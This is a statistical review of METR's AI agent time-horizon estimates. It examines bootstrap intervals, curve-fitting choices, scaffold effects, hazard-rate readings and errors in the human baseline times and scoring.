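By this test, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better on Vivaria. METR thinks Vivaria's agent software, including its prompts, suited them slightly better.

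The test compares average success rates rather than horizons. A few changed results on tasks near the horizon can move the horizon a lot while barely changing the average over 170 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by a third on Inspect, a larger relative change than o3's, but METR did not report a significant difference in the model's scores.

METR also compared the platforms task by task. Success rates were higher on Vivaria for 51 tasks and on Inspect for 31, but the difference was significant for only three tasks. With 170 tests at the 5% level, chance alone would produce about eight or nine such results. When METR ran three of the models on the new TH1.1 tasks, their horizons were almost the same on both platforms. For example, o3's was 116 minutes on Vivaria and 119 on Inspect. The choice of platform therefore seems to matter much less than the choice of tasks.

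A paired test on individual tasks still counts near-duplicates in a family as separate evidence. When Nguyen and Fithian compare statistical models, they avoid this by using the 79 families as their units. The same approach would make METR's platform test more conservative.

Additional runs reduce uncertainty more in a paired comparison than in a single estimate. If an agent's chance of success on each task is the same on both platforms, any observed difference comes entirely from random variation between runs, and doubling the number of runs halves the variance of that difference.

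### Errors that every resample shares

Resampling can only reveal errors that differ from one resample to the next. Every resample uses the same kind of curve, the same human time for each task, the same scoring rules and the same agent software. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every resample would give a horizon twice as long as it should be. Both ends of the interval would be doubled, but its width relative to the estimate would stay the same.

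The main things the bootstrap intervals leave out are listed below. The sizes for curve shape and human times come from an analysis METR published in March 2026, the size for scoring comes from Kwa and colleagues, and the last two come from METR's other work.

| Source of error | What stays the same in every round | An indication of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Curve shape | The logistic success curve | Reasonable alternatives lower recent 50% horizons by up to 35% |
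| Human times | One time for each task | Correcting for noise could lower frontier horizons by about 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from 0 to 60% |
| Scoring rules | The pass mark for each task | With partial credit, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon would be nearly two hours instead of about one |
| Scaffold | The agent's software and prompts | GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes on one platform and 6.0 on another |
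| Missing task types | Mostly self-contained software and research tasks | Horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter |

Some of these figures are more reliable than others. The GPT-4o difference includes some random variation between runs. Kwa and colleagues think partial credit overstates what recent models can do, since an average score of 0.5 is easier to reach than human-level performance half the time. Several of the errors could also overlap, so one can't simply add up the percentages.

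METR found that reasonable changes to its analysis generally leave the estimates inside the existing intervals. This is reassuring about the estimates' order of magnitude, but it doesn't mean the intervals account for those changes. Most of the changes lower the 50% horizons of recent models, so they would lower the intervals too. If a different curve lowered every resampled horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 by 35%, its interval of 5 to 66 hours would become roughly 3 to 43 hours.

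Of the things the bootstrap intervals leave out, METR is least certain about human times. Moss (2026), who reanalysed METR's data in *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, also warns that his own intervals are too narrow because he treats human times as known. He lacked some of the raw data needed to estimate them, and he thinks the effect could be large.

The scaffold, the software around the model, affects what the estimate means as well as its precision. Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks getting good performance out of o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and made at most minor changes for the other models. They describe their results as a reasonable lower bound on what the models can do. A bootstrap interval doesn't measure how much higher a model might score with a better scaffold.

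Missing task types are the hardest omission to quantify. No task in the original suite requires using a mouse or cooperating or competing with people or other agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks on 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource that can run out. The average task had 3.2 of these features, and none had more than 8. They estimated that writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15.

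Each additional messy feature lowered the agents' success rate by about 8 percentage points, after accounting for task length. No task in the suite has 12 messy features, so resampling the suite cannot produce one. The interval therefore applies to work similar to the tasks in the suite, and the success rate on much messier work could be well below what the interval implies.

### An interval without the logistic curve

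One commenter on Goel's post removed the assumption about curve shape by using only tasks close to the length in question. He estimated the agent's success rate at each length on a fine grid, from one minute upwards, using a local linear regression, which fits a straight line to nearby tasks. He kept a length as a possible horizon if the data did not rule out a 50% success rate there. The lengths he kept form a 95% confidence set.

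This procedure does not produce a single best estimate, so he plotted the median of each set.

His sets were only somewhat wider than METR's intervals, but the difference can be much larger for an agent near the top of the suite. Suppose the runs on each task all agree, so that every task counts as one pass or one failure. If an agent attempts five tasks near a given length and its true success rate there is 50%, it will pass all five or fail all five about 6% of the time. With fewer than six tasks, one therefore can't rule out a 50% success rate at the 5% level, even if the agent fails every task. Where the suite has only a handful of tasks at each length, the confidence set may have no upper end.

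METR ran into a related problem with a local regression on Opus 4.6's results. When it added noise to the human times to study their effect, some of the fitted curves never fell to 50%, so they gave no horizon. A logistic curve with a positive slope always gives one, but for an agent this strong, part of the estimate comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

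## The same results fitted with other curves and models

A bootstrap resamples the tasks but always fits the same kind of curve, so measuring how much the choice of curve matters requires fitting the same results in other ways. METR got an early indication of the effect of that choice from a mistake in its own software.

### A penalty on steep slopes

METR's published values of *h* and β were not quite the most probable ones until 3 March 2026, when METR corrected its estimates. As METR explained later that month, its software had been maximising

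C · Σ w · (S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)) − β²

with *C* set to 10. The sum is the log-likelihood, which METR had meant to use alone. The last term takes points away from steep curves, so the winning curve was always slightly flatter than the one that fits the results best. Statisticians call such a term regularisation. They often add one on purpose, to stop a fit from following noise in the data, but METR had no good reason to pull an agent's slope towards zero.

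Flattening the curve raises the 50% horizons of strong agents and lowers those of weak ones, because the curve stays roughly in place at the informative tasks and tilts around them. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds on 70% of two-hour tasks, changing the slope from 1 to 0.6 raised the 50% horizon by about three quarters. If an agent succeeds on only 30% of two-hour tasks, the 50% point is below two hours, and the same change lowers its horizon from 51 minutes to 29.

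The 80% horizon falls by about 30% for the strong agent and much further, from 13 minutes to 3, for the weak one.

METR found the same pattern in its real estimates, though the changes were smaller. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on those of earlier models. At 80%, it affected the horizons of earlier models more than those of recent ones. The penalty is still in the code, but *C* is now 100,000, which makes the penalty too weak to matter. The figures METR published in January 2026, including 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, predate the correction.

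A 20% error is small compared with an interval that extends a factor of two in each direction. But it raised the 50% horizons of all the strongest models, and the bootstrap could not have revealed it because every round used the same penalty.

### Eleven alternatives to the logistic fit

After finding one mistake, METR checked how much other reasonable choices would change the results. Most of these alternatives are meant to stop a few failures on very short tasks from flattening the whole curve.

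| Alternative | How it differs from METR's usual fit |
|---|---|
| Shared slope | All agents have the same β, and only *h* differs between them |
| Reliability ceiling | Every predicted success rate is multiplied by 0.995 |
| Ceiling with correlated runs | In addition, an agent's runs on one task share a success rate that can differ from the curve |
| Cauchy curve | 1/2 + arctan(x)/π replaces σ(x) |
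| Weibull curve | A curve from survival analysis replaces σ(x) |
| Least squares (two versions) | The fit minimises the squared gap between predicted and observed success rates, with a logistic or a Cauchy curve |
| No fixed formula (four versions) | Local regression, a monotone spline, isotonic regression or a rolling average follows the data |

These alternatives treat a failure on an easy task very differently. For an agent with a 12-hour horizon and a slope of 1, the plain logistic curve predicts a failure rate of 1 in 721 on one-minute tasks. The reliability ceiling raises this to about 1 in 157, and a Cauchy curve that is equally steep at the horizon predicts about 1 in 16. Least squares keeps the logistic curve, but the penalty for a single wrong prediction is its squared error, which cannot exceed 1, whereas the penalty under maximum likelihood has no upper limit.

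For Claude Opus 4.6, the model closest to the suite's ceiling at the time, the reasonable methods gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. Most lowered the 50% horizon, by up to 35%, and many raised the 80% horizon. Other models' estimates generally changed less.

One can recover approximate figures for four of the fits. METR gives their results after a correction for noisy human times, along with the percentage by which the correction changed each one. Working backwards gives these uncorrected horizons for Opus 4.6:

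| Fit | 50% horizon, all tasks | 50% horizon, private tasks only | 80% horizon, all tasks | 80% horizon, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 12.0 hours | 7.2 hours | 70 minutes | 51 minutes |
| Logistic with ceiling | 11.2 hours | 7.0 hours | 77 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Weibull | 11.2 hours | 7.5 hours | 68 minutes | 56 minutes |
| Logistic, shared slope | 8.4 hours | 5.8 hours | 96 minutes | 65 minutes |

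The ceiling and the Weibull curve barely change the estimate. The horizon fell to 9 hours when METR removed all of Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks, so a ceiling of 99.5% apparently accounts for too few of those failures to make much difference. Sharing the slope has a much larger effect. The ratio of the two horizons implies a shared slope of about 0.84, compared with 0.6 when Opus 4.6's slope is fitted separately.

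### Predicting results that the fit has not used

METR compared the fits by testing how well each one predicts results left out of the fitting. For each agent and task family, it removed that agent's runs on the family, fitted the curve to everything else and predicted the missing success rates. It then averaged the errors. METR removed whole families because fitting to near-duplicates of a task would make its result too easy to predict.

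The shared slope gave the best predictions, by both squared error and log-likelihood. METR had first tried pulling each agent's slope towards the average instead of towards zero, and the predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger. This led METR to the shared slope, which is equivalent to an infinitely strong pull.

Agents' true slopes may still differ. But a separate slope for each agent relies on that agent's results alone, so a few odd failures on easy tasks can change it substantially. The test shows that this noise reduces accuracy more than accounting for real differences between agents improves it.

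METR's test had a small flaw, because other agents' runs on the withheld family still influenced the shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian fixed this by withholding families from all agents at once. In their test, the shared slope was more accurate than separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures.

A shared slope also fixes the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. With a slope of 0.84, every agent's 80% horizon is about one fifth of its 50% horizon. This removes the tenfold gap for Opus 4.6 and the unusually short 80% horizon of Opus 4.5, but only because the method assumes that the ratio is the same for every agent. Testing whether newer agents are less consistent than older ones requires separate slopes, which are noisier estimates.

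Most of the other fits predicted results about equally well in METR's test, including the Weibull curve, the local regression and the logistic curve with the ceiling. The logistic fits with the mistaken and corrected penalties also did about equally well, although some of their horizon estimates differed by 20%. The test averages over all the tasks, and the curves make nearly the same predictions for most of them. For a strong agent, the curves differ mainly on the longest tasks, where there are few results to test them on.

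### Leaving out the public tasks

The choice of tasks can affect the estimate more than the choice of curve. Leaving out the 34 public tasks lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from the published figure of about 12 hours to about 7, a larger drop than any of the alternative curves produced. Also using a shared slope lowers it to about 5.8 hours.

RE-Bench accounts for most of the drop because its five tasks are among only 31 in the suite that last eight hours or more. Between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the success rate rose from 0% to 100% on one of the five, from 25% to 100% on another, from 25% to 86% on a third, and from 50% to 100% on a fourth. Together, these changes amount to just under three extra successes. By the earlier rule of thumb, that many extra successes among 31 tasks near the horizon could raise an estimate by up to about 85% at a slope of 0.6. The published horizon is 67% above the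 one from private tasks alone.

METR thinks the drop illustrates how much a few tasks can matter, though it also considers fitting to private tasks alone reasonable. The 80% horizons are consistently more sensitive to this choice, and they fall for most recent models.

### Letting difficulty vary with human time

All the logistic fits assume that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, so that an increase from two minutes to four has the same effect on the odds of failure as one from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and refitted the results of 26 agents on the 228 tasks in TH1.1.

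Their simpler model is

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

where α is the agent's ability. The function *f* converts human time into difficulty for AI agents. In the ordinary logistic fit it is a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian use a monotone spline, which is a smooth curve made of short polynomial pieces that can bend but never turn downwards. All 26 agents share the same *f* and the same β. METR had also tried splines, but with a separate one for each agent, and they did not beat the shared-slope logistic fit. Nguyen and Fithian think the separate curves were the likely reason.

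Their second model is an item-response model, which estimates each task's difficulty from the value of *f* for its human time, an adjustment for its family, and an adjustment for the task itself. If most agents fail a ten-minute task, its estimated difficulty is high even though the task is short. To predict success at a given human time, they average over the range of difficulties for tasks of that length.

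The main finding is that *f* is close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. This means a half-hour task in this suite is barely harder for AI agents than a two-minute one.

A flat stretch makes the horizon very sensitive to small changes in ability. Suppose an agent succeeds on 52% of two-minute tasks and 48% of half-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is perhaps eight minutes. If its success rate rises by two percentage points at every length, the horizon jumps to 30 minutes. A tenfold rise from 3 minutes to 30 therefore reflects a much smaller improvement in ability than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both cover the same distance on METR's chart.

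Nguyen and Fithian tested whether the new curves are better by splitting the task families into five groups and predicting each group from the other four. They used four scores, each with three ways of weighting the tasks. Two of the scores evaluate the horizon directly. For the 50% horizon, the score counts failures on tasks shorter than the estimated horizon and successes on longer ones. For the 80% horizon, a failure below the horizon counts four times as much as a success above it.

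Both models scored better on average than the shared-slope logistic fit on all 12 measures. Much of the improvement came from agents, mostly from the GPT-4 era, whose horizons of 2 to 15 minutes are in the flat stretch. For some of these agents, the new estimate is outside METR's original 95% interval, so the wrong curve shape shifted the estimate by more than the bootstrap interval covered. For most individual agents, though, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

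All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest agents, which is useful evidence that the flat stretch doesn't distort recent estimates. It is weaker evidence that the estimates are right, because all three fits use the same few long tasks, the same human times and a shared slope. The fits don't support the separate slope that puts Opus 4.6 at 12 hours instead of about 8.4.

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the agents' estimated abilities, rescaled to match METR's chart as closely as possible. The rescaled abilities explain 99.6% of the variance in METR's horizons on a logarithmic scale, and match them better than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates do. METR's horizon is therefore a good general score for ability on these tasks, even where it is a poor estimate of the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time.

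### Typical tasks and average success

Tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so "80% horizon" can mean two things. It can be the length at which an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task of typical difficulty, or the length at which its average success rate across all tasks of that length, easy and hard, is 80%. Statisticians call this average the marginal success rate.

An invented example shows how far apart these can be. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its success on tasks of typical difficulty follows a logistic curve with a slope of 2. A third of all tasks have typical difficulty for their length, a third are as hard as typical tasks 25 times as long, and a third are as easy as typical tasks 1/25 as long.

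For a typical task, the 80% horizon is one hour. But the agent fails nearly all the hard tasks of that length, so its average success rate is only about 60%. The average reaches 80% for tasks of about six minutes, where the agent passes almost all the easy and typical tasks and about 40% of the hard ones.

The 50% horizon is two hours under both definitions. At that length, the extra successes on easy tasks exactly offset the extra failures on hard ones.

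Moss fitted an item-response model to METR's results in which difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Moss found the 80% horizon differs by about a factor of ten depending on whether it is based on typical or average success. The average is the relevant figure for someone who wants to give an agent a task and knows only how long it would take a person, because nobody has removed the hard tasks in advance.

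The statistician Alexander Barry, who wrote METR's comparison of curves, agreed in his reply that the average is the right definition, but he thinks METR's method already comes close to it. METR fits one curve to all tasks, whatever their difficulty, so the hard short tasks and easy long ones flatten the slope and lower the 80% horizon. He therefore thinks the horizon needs no further reduction.

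Nguyen and Fithian's results support him on this point. Their second model averages over the spread in difficulty, but for the strongest agents its success curve is almost the same as the plain logistic curve with a shared slope. If METR's kind of curve described only typical tasks, the two curves should differ clearly at 80%.

Barry had also built his own Bayesian model, which averages over difficulty. Its 80% horizons for recent AI models were about twice as long as METR's, though mostly within the uncertainty. He suspected that Moss's model overstates the spread in difficulty because it treats estimated and measured human times alike. If an expert guesses two hours for a task that really takes six, the task looks unusually hard for its length. Barry avoided this problem by calculating horizons only from tasks with measured times, but he noted that very few of the longest tasks have them.

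Barry hadn't published the details of his model when he replied, and he offered his explanation of the difference as a guess. It is still plausible that METR's 80% horizons are too short, since correcting for noisy human times also raises most of them.

### Reading the curve as a risk of failure

A success curve that falls with task length resembles a survival curve, which shows the share of patients still alive after a given time. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed taking the resemblance literally. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate is then

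p = 2^(−t/h)

and the 50% horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds on 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and about 6% of eight-hour tasks.

One reason to expect this pattern, according to Ord, is that a task is a series of steps, and a mistake at any of them can end the attempt. A task with twice as many steps therefore has twice as many points where an attempt can fail.

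In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted Weibull curves, a standard tool in survival analysis, which can be written as

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

The risk of failure per minute (the hazard) is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of κ were below 1 for every model, with most around 0.6, and the figure for people was about 0.37. Ord concluded that agents become less likely to fail the further they get into a task, and that this effect is stronger in people.

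The logistic curve fitted Hamilton's data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but the difference was too small to establish which is better. Ord reports that at 99% reliability, the Weibull curve gives a horizon one twentieth as long as the logistic curve does. He slightly prefers the Weibull curve because he found it more plausible before considering the data, but he regards 99% horizons as deeply uncertain.

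### Why the curve can't show how the risk changes

The results show how often an agent succeeds on short tasks and on other, longer tasks, but not how its risk of failing changes during a task. If some tasks are riskier than others, the average can show a falling risk even when the risk doesn't fall during any single task.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Within each task, the risk of failure is constant. Averaged over both kinds, 28% of attempts fail in the first hour. Of those still going, 22% fail in the second hour, 12% in the fourth and only 7% in the eleventh. The average risk falls because attempts at the riskier tasks tend to fail early, so a growing share of the remaining attempts are at the safer ones. Demographers see the same effect in mortality statistics, where frail people tend to die first and the survivors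 look increasingly robust.

Zhao notes that Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper, and works out its implications. In Zhao's model, the risk in each task follows a common pattern multiplied by a factor specific to that task, and these factors have the same distribution at every task length. The common pattern is a Weibull curve with shape *k*. As with κ, a value below 1 means the risk falls during the task, and a value above 1 means it rises.

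Zhao proves that such a model can produce a logistic success curve with slope β if and only if *k* is at least β. A curve with a slope of 0.8 could therefore come from tasks with falling (*k* = 0.8), constant (*k* = 1) or rising (*k* = 2) risk. More tasks or more precise human times would not distinguish these cases, because all three produce exactly the same curve.

The same result holds for Hamilton's Weibull curves, so an estimate of κ = 0.6 means only that *k* is at least 0.6. When Zhao simulated tasks with a constant risk and enough variation between them, a Weibull fit gave κ = 0.53, which on Ord's reading would indicate a steeply falling risk.

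The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is a quick check on whether a constant risk is possible. If the ratio is a quarter or less, the logistic slope is 1 or less. For Opus 4.6 the ratio is about a tenth, so its curve is compatible with a risk that falls, stays constant or rises.

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the risk is constant, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task. If a model either always or never solves a given task, two successes on that task are as likely as one. Zhao shows that, in general, the chance of succeeding twice on a task of length *t* equals the chance of succeeding once on a task 2^(1/k) times as long.

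For Opus 4.6, Zhao estimates this multiple at 1.45, with a 95% interval from 1.22 to 1.90. The whole interval is below 2, which points to a rising risk, the opposite of what Ord and Hamilton inferred. In METR's two data releases, no interval from the main analyses was entirely within the range that would point to a falling risk.

The evidence for a rising risk is much less secure than the proof. If something else affects several runs of a task together, such as a fault in the computing infrastructure, the runs will agree more often and the risk will seem to rise. When Zhao used only pairs of runs from different batches, the interval for Opus 4.6 included a constant risk. In the main analysis, nine of the ten strongest agents in TH1.1 had intervals that pointed to a rising risk, but none did when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times.

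An estimate could also rise because difficulty for an agent grows faster than human time from one task to the next, and not because mistakes build up during an attempt. To tell these explanations apart, Zhao suggests running the same task at several lengths, for example by stopping at successive stages, with repeated attempts at each length.

### Predictions for longer tasks

These uncertainties matter most for tasks longer than any in the suite. The table below gives the success rates that three curves predict for an agent with a 12-hour horizon. The logistic curve has a slope of 0.73, which gives it the same 80% horizon as a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6.

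| Human time | Constant risk | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Logistic, β = 0.73 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 84% | 74% | 73% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 38% |
| 48 hours | 6% | 20% | 27% |
| 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 16% |
| 480 hours | almost 0% | 0.2% | 6% |

Up to 30 hours, where TH1.1 ends, the Weibull and logistic curves are within four percentage points of each other. Telling them apart at 24 hours would take more than a thousand independent tasks of that length. For work that takes a person 480 hours, or 12 working weeks, the logistic prediction is about 35 times as high as the Weibull one.

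Even a correct average curve wouldn't show how an agent's chance of success changes when a single project gets longer. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on a 12-hour project, and the project then doubles in length. If the risk of failure stays constant during the project, the chance of success falls to 25%. If the risk falls as the project goes on, with *k* = 0.6, the chance falls only to 35%. Agents with the same average curve could fit either case, so the curve alone is no reason to expect an agent that has got through the first day of a long project to do better on the second.

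The relation between human time and difficulty may also change. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay close to a straight line beyond 30 hours, and they warn that checks based on a straight-line fit would not reveal a bend. If tasks of one to five days are about equally hard for agents, as tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are, a small improvement could move an agent's horizon from one day to five. If difficulty instead rises steeply after the first day, horizons could stay near one day for some time while agents keep improving.

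## Errors in task lengths and in scoring

Every fit so far uses each task's human time and the share of the agent's runs on that task that passed. Resampling the tasks or choosing a better curve will not correct errors in these figures.

### How accurate the human times are

METR has timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks in TH1.1 that last eight hours or more. Researchers estimated the times for the other 26, sometimes consulting an expert. TH1.1 has more than twice as many of these long tasks as the original suite, but the number with measured times fell from 6 to 5.

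In his analysis for METR, Barry measured the errors in both baselines and estimates of task length. For baselines, he assumed that each person's time equals the task's true length multiplied by a random factor, and he calculated the factor's spread from tasks that more than one person had completed. For estimates, he compared them with successful baselines for the same tasks. The estimates were made first, so the baselines could not have influenced them.

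He found that 80% of single baselines fall within about three times the true length, and 80% of estimates within about four times. Averaging several baselines reduces the noise:

| Source of the human time | Standard deviation (natural log) | Factor that covers 80% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 0.78 | 2.7 |
| Four baselines | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| A researcher's estimate | 1.05 | 3.8 |

By these figures, a researcher's estimate of a task's length contains about half as much information as one timed attempt. If the estimate is 16 hours, the 80% range is from about 4 hours to more than 60.

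The figure for estimates may be too optimistic for the longest tasks, because it comes from tasks that people finished. METR mostly uses estimates for tasks that nobody attempted or completed.

### Why the longest recorded times are probably too long

If a researcher's estimate of 16 hours for a task is off by a factor of four, the task really takes either 4 hours or 64. An overestimate is more likely, because the suite has plenty of tasks that take about 4 hours and none with a recorded time above 30. Extreme values in noisy data are usually exaggerated for this reason.

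For example, suppose that the tasks' true lengths follow a log-normal distribution with a median of one hour and a typical spread of a factor of six. The best guess for the true length of a task estimated at 16 hours is then about 8 hours. If the 16 hours came from four successful baselines instead of an estimate, the best guess would be about 14 hours.

This raises the 50% horizons of agents near the ceiling. An agent that passes half of the tasks labelled 16 hours gets a horizon of about 16 hours, even if those tasks typically take people 8 hours. For an agent with a one-hour horizon, overestimates and underestimates are about equally common among the tasks that affect its estimate, so they largely cancel. Noise also flattens the fitted curve, which raises a strong agent's 50% horizon, as METR's mistaken penalty on steep slopes did.

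Errors in task length don't cancel at the 80% horizon, even in the middle of the suite. An agent with a true 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 1 succeeds on 80% of one-hour tasks. If half of the tasks labelled one hour really take four hours and the other half take 15 minutes, the agent passes 50% of the four-hour tasks and 94% of the 15-minute ones, or 72% overall. The harder tasks lower its success rate more than the easier ones raise it, because the rate is already close to 100%. With errors of this size at every length, the agent's observed success rate reaches 80% at about 35 minutes instead of an hour, while the 50% point stays at four hours.

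### Capping long tasks at eight hours

As a simple first correction, Barry lowered every task time above eight hours to eight hours and refitted the curves. He chose eight hours because he thought several tasks really do take at least that long. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10 to 15%, while the 80% horizons and the horizons of older models changed less.

Even with estimated task lengths capped at eight hours, some models had 50% horizons above eight hours. Barry takes this as a sign that the long horizons don't come from a few wildly overestimated tasks. The cap does rule out the simplest version of that explanation, in which a task labelled 25 hours really takes eight. But, as he points out, it doesn't correct a two-hour task estimated at six hours. It also leaves a four-hour task estimated at 16 hours at twice its true length. A horizon above eight hours is also longer than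 every task in the capped data, so it depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

### Estimating the horizon without noise

His second method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), adds more errors to the recorded times and measures how the horizon changes. It does this because the existing errors can't be removed without knowing the true times. If the extra noise raises the estimate, the noise already in the data has presumably raised it too.

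The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the amount of noise already in the data. Barry used a variance (on the log scale) of 0.78²/n for a task with *n* successful baselines and 1.05² for an estimate. He left the very short SWAA tasks unchanged, since they barely affect the results.
2. Multiply each task's recorded time by a random factor whose variance is λ times as large. With λ = 1, this adds as much noise as the data already contain. Repeat this 200 times for each value of λ.
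3. Fit the success curve to each of these noisier data sets, and divide the new horizon by the original one.
4. Fit the formula e^(cλ) to the ratios, where *c* shows how quickly the horizon grows with added noise.
5. Set λ to −1, which stands for data with no noise. The corrected horizon is the original one multiplied by e^(−c).

For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction lowers the 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 38 minutes, a drop of 36%. This drop implies that *c* is about 0.45, so adding the same amount of noise again would raise the uncorrected estimate by a little under 60%, to almost 19 hours. The correction raises the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes.

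Barry warns against relying heavily on these figures. The last step extrapolates beyond anything he could simulate, and he isn't sure how much noise the data contain or what form it takes. When he added about as much noise as he thinks the data already contain, the middle 95% of simulation results ranged from no change to a 150% increase, or from 12 to 30 hours for Opus 4.6. He calculated a single corrected value for each model, without an interval.

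His results for different curves are easier to rely on than any one of the numbers. These are the corrected 50% horizons for Opus 4.6:

| Fit | All tasks | Private tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate slopes | 7 h 38 min | 5 h 20 min |
| Logistic with ceiling | 7 h 4 min | 5 h 9 min |
| Weibull | 6 h 49 min | 5 h 13 min |
| Logistic, shared slope | 7 h 51 min | 5 h 36 min |

Before the correction, the estimates from all tasks ranged from 8.4 to 12 hours. Afterwards they are within about an hour of each other. The shared-slope estimate falls by only 6%, probably because a few mislabelled long tasks have little effect on a slope that depends on every agent's results. The choice of curve and the noise in human times are therefore largely the same problem, and reducing an estimate by a third for each would count that problem twice.

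The correction made little difference to the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. This fits with METR's account of the original paper, in which adding independent noise to the baselines hardly changed the results. The noise has become a problem because the best models' horizons now fall in the part of the suite where the times are least reliable.

### Errors that the human times have in common

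SIMEX corrects for errors that vary independently from task to task. If the baseliners were all slower than the average professional, every measured time would be too long, and SIMEX would not correct for that.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), finds that systematic errors in the human times could affect the horizons much more than random ones. Including the random uncertainty in those times widens the horizons' confidence intervals by only 14%, because random errors on many tasks partly cancel. An error shared across tasks doesn't cancel, and one as large as the typical spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A 12-hour horizon would become about 5 hours or about 28. Barry's figure for single baselines implies a similar spread, a factor of 2.2.

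The rules for turning human attempts into task times matter more than the noise in any single attempt. METR had to decide how to treat failed attempts, how to average the successful ones, and whom to recruit.

### Failed attempts

Of the 558 baselines that Kwa and colleagues collected for the HCAST and RE-Bench tasks in the original suite, 286 succeeded. The human times are based only on those 286.

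Suppose one person completes a task in two hours, another needs four, and a third gives up after eight. The geometric mean of the successful times is 2 hours 50 minutes. Counting the third person as finishing at eight hours raises the mean to four hours, which is still too low because that person would have needed longer. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with such incomplete times, the third attempt is treated as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours.

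METR agrees that including failed attempts would lengthen the measured times. It leaves them out because people often gave up out of boredom or because of the payment scheme. That is a good reason to ignore someone who barely tried, but a weaker reason to ignore someone who worked hard for six hours and then got bored, since that person still hadn't finished in six hours.

In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28 to 47%, while Barry's noise correction lowers them for frontier models. Applying both to Opus 4.6 would give roughly 10 to 11 hours, not far below the published figure. This estimate is rough because both corrections change the same human times and may interact.

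People's failures also make a 50% success rate harder to interpret. If the baseliners succeeded only about half the time, an agent that does the same may already match them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* argues for comparing agents with the baseliners' own imperfect success rates instead of a fixed 50% on ever longer tasks. METR has given these human success rates little weight because the baseliners had weak incentives to finish long tasks. Both points are reasonable, but a success rate that depends on how much METR paid people to persist is a poor standard for human ability.

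### Which average to use

METR estimates that using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%. Barry's noise model agrees. If times are log-normal with a standard deviation σ on the log scale, the expected ratio of the two means for *n* attempts is

e^((σ²/2)(1 − 1/n))

With σ = 0.78 and four successful attempts, this is 1.26.

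Both averages are valid. For log-normal times, the geometric mean estimates how long the median person takes. The arithmetic mean estimates the time an employer should expect to pay for, including the occasional person who takes three times as long as everyone else. METR considers its choices reasonable judgement calls and says consistency mattered most. Consistency keeps comparisons between models fair, but it doesn't determine whether a horizon should be reported as 12 hours or 15.

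### Who the baseliners were

The harshest criticism of the human times comes from Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*. METR found its HCAST baseliners mainly through its employees' professional networks. They typically had more than three years' experience or a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities. The 140 baseliners did about four tasks each, and Witkin calculates that the original suite had around three successful baselines per task. He calls it unscientific to generalise from so few people in one social circle to software engineers in general, let alone to all humans.

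The small number of people per task matters less than he suggests. With three baselines, the error is up to a factor of 1.8 in 80% of cases. That is large for one task, but it partly averages out over a hundred tasks. His point about recruitment is stronger, because a bias in the pool doesn't average out. But he gives no evidence of how large the bias is, and METR doesn't claim to measure the average engineer. It describes its baseliners as skilled professionals and accepts that the best engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. If METR used those engineers as the baseline, the human times and the horizons would both be shorter.

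Witkin also objects that METR paid by the hour, so slower people earned more. The pay was $50 to $100 an hour, plus two bonuses. Anyone who succeeded received half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time for the task, and anyone who also beat all the others received the full rate multiplied by that average.

Suppose the rate is $100 an hour and the average time is two hours. Someone who succeeds in four hours earns $400 plus a $100 bonus, or $125 an hour. Someone who finishes fastest, in 1.5 hours, earns $150 plus $300 in bonuses, or $300 an hour. The slower worker earns $50 more in total, so Witkin is right that there was an incentive to work slowly. But it would appeal only to people who had no better use for the extra two and a half hours or little hope of being fastest.

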